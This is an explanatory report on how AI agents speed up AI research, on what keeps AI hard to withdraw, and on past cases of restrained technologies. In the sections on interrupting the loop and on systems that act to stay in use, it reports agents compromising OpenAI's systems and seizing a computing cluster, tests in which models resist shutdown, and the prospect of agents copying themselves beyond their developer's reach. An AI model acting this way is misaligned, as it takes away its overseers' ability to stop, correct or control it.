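More detailed figures that OpenAI published in November estimate that in October its agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that this was up from 23% in March, and that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation.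 Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the agents failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running finished models).

At OpenAI, the use of AI agents is growing faster than their success. The median researcher there used just over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. This rise fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, but the dollar figures don't measure what the agents achieve. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model that they discussed. They did say that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

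Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" in a stricter sense, to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The company writes that it has not reached that point and that doing so "is not inevitable". Still, by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it added to its products and systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as they could without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, and the programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial also overestimated what AI did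 for them.

By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

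Anthropic has also tested Claude on more open-ended research. Two researchers spent a week on the problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours of running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

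Evidence that Claude can choose a good direction is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked various models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. Anthropic picked only moments when people had chosen badly, so this doesn't show that Claude generally chooses better than people do.

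### Why more output need not mean faster progress

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

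This is possible because writing code is only part of research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of them spent writing code and five waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project still takes about 5.6 weeks, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, the whole goes faster by a factor of

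1/((1 − s) + s/k).

If AI can speed up only half the work on a project, the project can never go more than twice as fast, however quickly AI writes code. Human review also limits the speedup if people can't read code as fast as AI writes it. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and thinks computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks shrink.

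A feedback loop doesn't remove such limits. Suppose a company takes six months to develop a model, and each new model halves the time the next one takes. The table compares this with a case where two of the six months are a training run that AI can't shorten.

| Model | Months to develop if AI shortens everything | Months if training always takes two |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 3 | 4 |
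| Third | 1.5 | 3 |
| Fourth | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Fifth | 0.4 | 2.25 |

In the first case, the company could develop any number of models within a year, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on never adds up to more than 12 months. This is the runaway process that people usually fear. In the second case, development time levels off at two months, so the company ends up developing models three times as fast as it did at first.

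Researchers disagree about how much other limits hold back AI progress when researchers become more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an estimate by Anthropic that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what it had observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, guesses that about fivefold would be enough. Suppose that, with computing power held fixed, the rate of progress is proportional to Lᵃ, where L is the researchers' output. Then a is ln 2/ln 40, or 0.19, on Anthropic's estimate and ln 2/ln 5, or 0.43, on Redwood's. If staff really did produce four times as much, progress would be 30% faster on Anthropic's estimate and about 80% faster on Redwood's.

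The best outside evidence comes from METR, which evaluates AI models and spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, according to a summary by Globaia, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. AI was mainly helping researchers and could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

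METR had no control group, and gains on well-specified tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. Readers also can't check much of its reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

The think tank IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. IFP adds that even full automation of AI research might do no more than keep the present trend going, because each improvement may take more work to find than the last.

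This may also explain an apparent change of mind at Google DeepMind. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). If progress would otherwise have slowed, AI could have contributed a great deal without making progress faster than before. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a faster launch schedule, and a company can release models more often without improving them more each year.

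The evidence makes it likely that AI has about doubled the speed of work at one leading developer, but it does not show a runaway feedback loop. Even a constant twofold speedup halves the time governments have to respond to each new capability, which is part of the reason for the recent proposals to pace development.

### What happened when OpenAI interrupted the loop

Developers can interrupt AI systems' work on AI development because it runs on the developers' own computers. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems in the incident that also affected Hugging Face. It temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

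On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra model again because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power devoted to this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. But training on other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall and implies that the total dropped by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing power "remains valuable and flexible", so researchers will find other uses for it when a rule stops them using it for one model. A limit on particular models may therefore achieve little unless it also covers how the company uses the freed chips.

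### AI inside the organizations that would remove it

Employees at AI companies are already less likely to ask each other for help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions where colleagues could bring broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up in exchange for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. Someone who accepts that trade must expect 60 people with agents to do about as much as 100 without them, or roughly 1.7 times as much each. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that losing the agents would hurt the teams' work.

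Apart from any loss of skill, AI-written code creates a longer-lasting dependence on AI. The programs still run after the AI is gone, but someone has to fix them when they break. If a team hypothetically used AI for two years and added code eight times as fast as before, it would have 16 years' worth of new code at its old pace. If maintaining one year's worth takes a tenth of the team's time, maintaining all of it without AI would take 160%. The team would have to hire people or abandon some of the software, and new hires would have to study code that their colleagues may never have read closely. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

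Dependence on older software has caused similar trouble. In April 2020, when the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's benefits system still depended on it. Few working programmers had learned the language, but the state had never found a good time to replace the system.

AI can also make it easier for an organization to stop using AI. Before switching its agents off, the organization could have them quickly document its software, translate old programs into a language its staff know, and delete unused code, so that staff could manage without the agents. But managers would have to order this work while the agents were still available, and customers would not notice the results.

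Managers and officials also take advice from AI, and some of that advice may be about AI itself. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. A ministry that wanted to know what it would cost to give up AI might well use AI to prepare the estimate, which could be biased even if nobody intended it. Laurito, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two products, research papers or films, one described by a person and the other by AI. The models chose the option with the AI-written description more often than a small group of human judges did. Favoring AI-written descriptions is not the same as favoring the continued use of AI, so this is only weak evidence of bias in policy advice. A minister could also ask for estimates from people who had not used AI to prepare them, if the ministry still employed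 such people.

### Gradual disempowerment

The computer scientist Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) developed this concern into a general theory in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. These people can refuse to cooperate, which gives them some influence even where they have no vote.

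Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper at most of the work people do. Companies that replace their staff outcompete those that don't. As wages fall, the government gets a larger share of its revenue from the owners of AI, so it has more reason to please them. AI also writes more of what people read and watch, which influences what they want. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because people with less money and less influence over the news have more trouble winning political fights. Eventually, people might want to withdraw AI but have no way of making any institution do it, even if nobody planned this and the AI systems weren't hostile.

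Some countries that depend on oil show part of this pattern. Their rulers can pay for an army and police without taxing the population much, and many of them allow little political opposition. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so large revenues that don't depend on citizens' work need not weaken a government that citizens already control. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and courts, and that AI might remove even that need.

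Retired people are a similar test of the idea that people lose power as soon as employers stop needing them. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them generously because they vote, which counts against the idea. But elections bind a government only if officials, judges and soldiers uphold the result, and the theory assumes that AI would eventually do those jobs too.

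The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that would slow the decline. They describe a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", although people who lose jobs and status usually organize. For this reason, he considers the theory a form of technological determinism. He also argues that how people interpret AI matters, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. If enough people expect disempowerment, they may cause a sudden political break, which he calls a "social singularity", before AI is powerful enough to disempower anyone.

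If that is right, making the prediction could prevent it from coming true. Some opposition has already appeared, including a recent proposal to ban AI data centers, and IFP fears that a backlash could produce badly designed measures of this kind. But Jedlička shows only that people would probably resist, not that they would win. Strikes and tax revolts work best while employers and governments still need the people involved. Americans still do most of their work without AI, so they have lost little of this power so far. Both accounts can therefore be right, with early resistance likely to succeed and late resistance much less likely to.

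Another reply is that AI loyal to its users would warn them of the danger. A citizen could ask it which policies would leave people without influence, and a union could use it to negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because each company's loyal AI would help it compete. A manager who knows that replacing staff weakens everyone's position in the long run may still do it if rivals will do the same. Loyal AI could help people negotiate rules against this, but people would still have to accept them.

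### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

People sometimes defend an AI system for its own sake. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many users liked its warm and often flattering manner. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner, and others complained that the new model was worse for their work. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

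On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, which could have meant several hundred thousand people. It added that users could now make newer models sound warmer. By then, several families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to relatives' suicides. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

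Their attachment therefore kept the model in the app for about six months, but the company still withdrew it once most people had moved to something else. The case is also little evidence of what would happen if AI were withdrawn altogether, because everyone who lost GPT-4o could still use another chatbot. A ban on all chatbots would affect far more people and leave them with no close substitute.

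Strong attachment seems to be rare among users but common enough to matter politically. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or around 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a four-week trial with 981 participants, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that people who chose to use a chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers could not tell how much of this the chatbot had caused, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

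Something similar happened in February 2023, when the maker of the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Many users described the change as a bereavement, and the next month the company restored the feature for people who had joined before it was removed. Companies that earn money from attached users have a reason to give in to them, and may also keep whatever style of conversation makes people come back. As a result, a model can stay in use longer even if it has no tendency to preserve itself.

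Besides attachment, Jedlička lists reactance, the tendency to resist when someone takes away a choice. Reactance can make people defend a chatbot that a company removes, but it can also turn them against AI that an employer forces on them.

### Would it be wrong to switch AI off?

Users who think an AI system can suffer have a moral as well as a personal reason to object to its withdrawal. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, about one in five American adults thought that some existing AI systems were sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether AI could have experiences, and no test can settle the question.

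Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake. On 8 October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, which took effect on 12 November. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the ban applies only in extreme cases and doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research.

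Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. In 2025 he had made a different argument, predicting that AI which merely seemed conscious would persuade many people to campaign for its rights.

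The second argument is more relevant to withdrawal. A government that wanted to shut down a popular system might face opposition from people who thought the shutdown was a kind of killing, as well as from the system's customers. Suleyman's argument about training is plausible but needs evidence, since a model could treat its own welfare as important and still accept a human decision to stop it. His position also carries a risk, because if AI systems turned out to have experiences, companies that had refused to consider the possibility might have caused suffering on a very large scale.

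Moral status would not by itself make it wrong to switch a system off. A paused model can start again unchanged if someone keeps its weights, so a pause is more like a long sleep than like death. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists. This promise makes retiring a model easier to defend, but it conflicts with the permanent deletion that some plans for withdrawing dangerous AI would require. If a system were suffering, concern for its welfare could also be a reason to turn it off.

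People's treatment of animals suggests that moral objections to switching off AI would be weak where they conflicted with economic interests. Most people accept that pigs and chickens can suffer, yet farmers still slaughter tens of billions of animals a year. With AI, however, the moral objections would often favour the same outcome as the developer's profits. A company could sincerely defend its product's welfare and also benefit from doing so. Utah pre-emptively passed a law in 2024 that prevents the state from recognizing AI as a legal person.

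### Systems that act to stay in use

Tests have found that some AI models resist being shut down, so developers can't assume a model will always comply with a decision to stop it. The tests don't show how often models would resist in ordinary use, or that they fear being switched off. A model that has learned to finish its task may resist a shutdown only because it would prevent the model from finishing.

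Resistance also matters only if the model can interfere with the shutdown. A chatbot that objects in writing can't stop its owner from turning off the server. An agent that controls other computers has more options, and the agents in OpenAI's July incident took over one of the company's computing clusters, according to IFP. OpenAI was still able to shut down the service they had used and rebuild it with tighter restrictions, because it owned the affected systems and had found out what the agents were doing. A developer might have neither advantage if a more capable agent copied itself to computers outside the developer's control.

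## Technologies that were restrained or abandoned

Rivalry, sunk costs and dependence have favored many technologies besides AI, yet people have withdrawn some of them and refused to adopt others. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a "surprising array" of such cases, including technologies that many people at the time thought inevitable. The cases need a close look because some of the technologies were losing money anyway, and some of the restraints later failed.

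CFCs and nuclear power were already in wide commercial use when governments turned against them. Supersonic airliners met opposition before they entered service, but Concorde still carried passengers for 27 years. Solar geoengineering, human cloning and heritable gene editing have never been widely used. The other cases are nuclear weapons programs, biological weapons and guns in Tokugawa Japan.

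### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that General Motors' laboratories developed in the 1920s for refrigerators. Unlike earlier refrigerants, they were neither poisonous nor flammable, and companies later used them in air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. One chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reaction doesn't use it up.

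American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half (Sunstein 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans. European governments refused to follow, and US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Acting alone helped foreign competitors, as opponents of unilateral restraint would expect.

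The danger then seemed to recede. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped funding research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained available. But in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. DuPont endorsed international limits the next year, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones comply. Falkner (2005) considers the 1987 agreement only a partial solution and credits later developments with transforming it.

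In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, less than a week after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. The company said it was simply following the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think it had made the important decision in 1986, for commercial reasons. Its main CFCs earned little, whereas the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals could make them. DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs to create a market for the substitutes. Both explanations can be true, since governments would probably not have restricted CFCs without the ozone hole.

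Customers could bear the higher prices because CFCs were a small part of the cost of the products they bought. *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (National Academies, 1992) gives a CFC price of $2,250 a tonne. At that price, the roughly 200 grams in a home refrigerator's cooling circuit cost about 45 cents, and a tenfold increase would have added about $4.

The United States also expected to gain much from the cuts. Government economists and the Environmental Protection Agency concluded that ozone loss would cause more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Sunstein argues that the United States would have benefited from making the required cuts even if no other country had. It therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because cutting was the better choice whatever other countries did.

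Forecasts of the cost differed widely. The National Academies expected a phase-out to cost about $2.0 billion a year in the United States, or roughly $8 per American, and $6.3 billion a year worldwide. Lieberman (1994), in *The High Cost of Cool*, forecast $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone, which is two to five times the National Academies' American figure per year. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, published Lieberman's estimate. Maxwell and Briscoe later found that demand for the main CFCs had fallen faster than DuPont expected, partly because manufacturers found ways to avoid using any similar chemical. Electronics companies, for example, cleaned circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them. This suggests the lower forecast was closer, although Maxwell and Briscoe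 did not add up the total cost.

The restraint has mostly held. Every country has ratified the protocol, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The head of the UN Ozone Secretariat said in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029. The Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026), the US weather and oceans agency, attributes this to unusual weather. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if these chemicals were still at their 2000 level.

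The protocol has also had failures. Some factories in eastern China secretly made a banned CFC after 2012, but monitoring stations detected the gas, and emissions fell again by 2019. A legal exemption is now a bigger problem. It lets companies use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks (ingredients for other chemicals), because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes. Together, these figures imply emissions about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% escaped. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western et al., 2026) estimates that these emissions could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven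 years. Susan Solomon, who worked on the study, calls feedstocks "a bug in the system" in MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery*.

Manufacturers kept making refrigerators after they stopped using CFCs. Many switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but do warm the climate, so in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs as well.

### Nuclear power in Italy, Germany and the United States

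In the 1960s, nuclear power seemed certain to grow, and utilities expected it to become the cheapest source of electricity. Italy and Germany later closed all their reactors. The United States kept most of its reactors running but almost stopped building new ones.

Italy held a referendum on nuclear power in November 1987, a year and a half after the explosion at Chernobyl. Italians voted on narrow questions, such as the government's power to override local authorities that refused to have a reactor, rather than on whether to close the country's reactors. Large majorities voted against the industry, politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and the last reactors shut in 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but about 94% of voters rejected its plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Italy still has no working reactors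 and imports electricity, some of it from French nuclear plants. In October 2025 its cabinet approved a bill that would allow new reactors.

Germany gave up nuclear power after several changes of policy, although it had supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity in 2010. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a phase-out law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after Fukushima and ordered eight of the country's 17 reactors to stay shut. The next government kept the last three running for a few extra months when Russia cut gas supplies, and they closed in April 2023.

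Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that Germany's closure of nuclear plants after Fukushima cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that was the cost of deaths from air pollution, because coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost electricity. They concluded that the risk of a very costly nuclear accident would have to be much larger than standard estimates to justify the phase-out. Germany would now find it hard to reverse course, because its utilities have been dismantling the plants. They blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen in October 2025.

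Rising costs were the main reason construction of nuclear power plants stopped in the United States. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarizes research by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. At first, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost of building a kilowatt of capacity by a constant fraction. But from about 1970, costs rose in the United States and, much more slowly, in France. Korzekwa blames regulation and public opposition, which made each plant more expensive and left engineers with fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply.

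He attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight, which is probably too simple. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates raised the cost of plants that took a decade to build. Utilities had already cancelled dozens of orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The American retreat from nuclear power was therefore partly restraint and partly a response to bad investments, and the two reinforced each other.

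U.S. utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear reactors, but about 94 others still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. The project cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

Interest in nuclear power has since revived, partly because of AI. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor's owner had closed it in 2019 because it was losing money, and now planned to restart it. In October 2025 the US government and the owners of the reactor maker Westinghouse announced a plan for at least $80 billion of new reactors. Other countries never stopped building reactors, and the world's reactors produced more electricity in 2024 than in any earlier year. Restraint in three rich countries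 changed where the industry grew and probably slowed it, but did not end it.

### Supersonic passenger flight

Concorde, which Britain and France developed together, carried about 100 passengers across the Atlantic in three and a half hours, less than half the usual time. It entered service in 1976 and flew its last passengers in October 2003, and no airline has sold supersonic flights since.

In March 1971 the US Congress ended funding for a supersonic airliner that Boeing was designing, after a campaign over its cost, its noise and the damage its exhaust might do to the ozone layer. In April 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States, because the sonic boom disturbs people along the whole route. The ban ruled out profitable routes such as New York to Los Angeles.

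But airlines had already lost interest. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, three months before the ban took effect. The aircraft used about as much fuel to cross the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 carrying roughly four times as many people, and oil prices quadrupled within a year. Only 14 Concordes ever carried paying passengers, all for British Airways and Air France. The British and French governments had paid to develop the planes and sold them on very generous terms. The Soviet Union's Tu-144 fared worse, making only 55 scheduled passenger flights before Aeroflot withdrew it in 1978.

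An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, and the fleet returned to service just as demand for air travel fell after the attacks of September 2001. The airlines retired Concorde because too few people bought tickets and maintenance was becoming more expensive. No government ordered them to stop. Concorde is therefore mainly an example of a technology abandoned for its cost, and giving it up was a small loss, since passengers could still cross the Atlantic in seven or eight hours.

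The legal restraint is weakening. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land and replace it with noise limits. The American company Boom Supersonic had flown a small test aircraft faster than sound that January, and hopes to carry passengers around the end of the decade. If it succeeds, supersonic passenger travel will seem to have been interrupted for almost 30 years rather than abandoned.

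### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the best-known version, aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions also put particles there, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying would directly cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and could prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of climate damage a year by mid-century. It also estimates that side effects, such as weaker solar power, could cost up to about $100 billion a year. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest costs, the benefit would be about nine times the cost.

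However, most of the benefit would go to other countries. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would have a net gain of only about $10 billion a year, roughly 0.03% of American GDP. That gain is a much weaker incentive than the global figure would be, and a government could easily give it up to avoid a diplomatic crisis.

These estimates also depend on AI Impacts' judgement that the risks are much smaller than those of climate change. Many researchers disagree, and hundreds have signed a 2022 open letter asking governments to renounce the technology. The particles could shift rainfall or damage the ozone layer. If a country used them for decades while greenhouse gases accumulated, suddenly stopping would make the world warm very fast, so widespread use could be hard to reverse.

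No treaty specifically bans solar geoengineering. Scientists restrained it mainly by declining to study it, and published only one or two papers a year on the subject before 2006. That year Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for research on ozone, argued that the idea deserved serious research. By 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor experiments still met resistance. A British team cancelled a test with a balloon and a hose in 2012, partly because of a dispute over patents. In 2021 Harvard researchers called off a balloon flight in Sweden after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of northern Europe. The flight would only have tested equipment, without releasing particles. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

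AI Impacts argues that this opposition sustains itself. Large countries won't use geoengineering without experiments that show it is safe, and opponents object to the experiments because nobody has shown it is safe. Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has used geoengineering yet, because it would work within months or years and the harm from warming is not yet very great. Governments may be waiting until they need it. If so, only the lack of research is evidence of restraint.

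That restraint is weakening too. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes growing interest in using geoengineering as an emergency remedy now that warming has begun to pass 1.5°C. An American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulfur dioxide in Mexico in 2022, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. In 2025 a British government agency committed £57 million to research that includes small outdoor experiments, and Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million to develop particles and ways of spraying them. Florida banned geoengineering the same year. Nobody has yet tried it on a scale that could affect the climate.

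### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many people expected human clones to follow within years. Nineteen European countries signed an agreement in January 1998 to ban human cloning, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, because governments disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research. The United States has no federal law that specifically forbids cloning a person, although several states do.

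No one is known to have cloned a human being. A company linked to a religious sect claimed a birth in 2002 but never produced evidence. Bans on human cloning were fairly easy to keep because the technology was dangerous and few people wanted it, since almost anyone who wants a child has a safer way of having one. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb from 277 attempts. In 2018, Chinese researchers announced that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method, implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies.

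People use cloning where there is a market for it and the law allows it. Companies sell cloned dogs for about $50,000, and horse breeders clone champion polo ponies. The restraint applies to cloning people, and society has lost very little because of it.

Heritable gene editing is more tempting because it could prevent disease. It changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, introduced in 2012, made this much easier. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it.

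He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, defied the scientific norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child was born later. The edits did not exactly reproduce the natural mutation that gives some people resistance, and may not have reached every cell in the girls' bodies. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had safe ways to stop him passing it on, so He Jiankui had exposed the children to unknown risks for little benefit. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

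In this case, the rules did not stop a determined scientist with ordinary laboratory equipment. But scientists around the world condemned him, China tightened its laws, and the three children whose genes he edited still appear to be the only ones.

Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. Gene editing would help most the few couples who can't produce an unaffected embryo. It might one day also let parents reduce the risk of common diseases or choose traits, and the market for those uses could be much larger.

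In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless research established that the method was safe. Two other start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have similar aims. Since 2015 Congress has barred US regulators from considering applications for clinical trials of embryo editing, so the companies would need the law to change or would have to run trials in a more permissive country. In May 2025, months before Preventive's announcement, three scientific and industry groups for gene therapy had called for a ten-year international moratorium.

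### Nuclear weapons programs

The first attempt to restrain nuclear weapons, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. The United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews studies that attribute the plan's failure to rising Cold War tensions, excessive secrecy and concerns about sovereignty. According to one of them, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

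Attempts to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons have been much more successful. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 programs that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. At least seven in ten of these programs have not produced a lasting arsenal.

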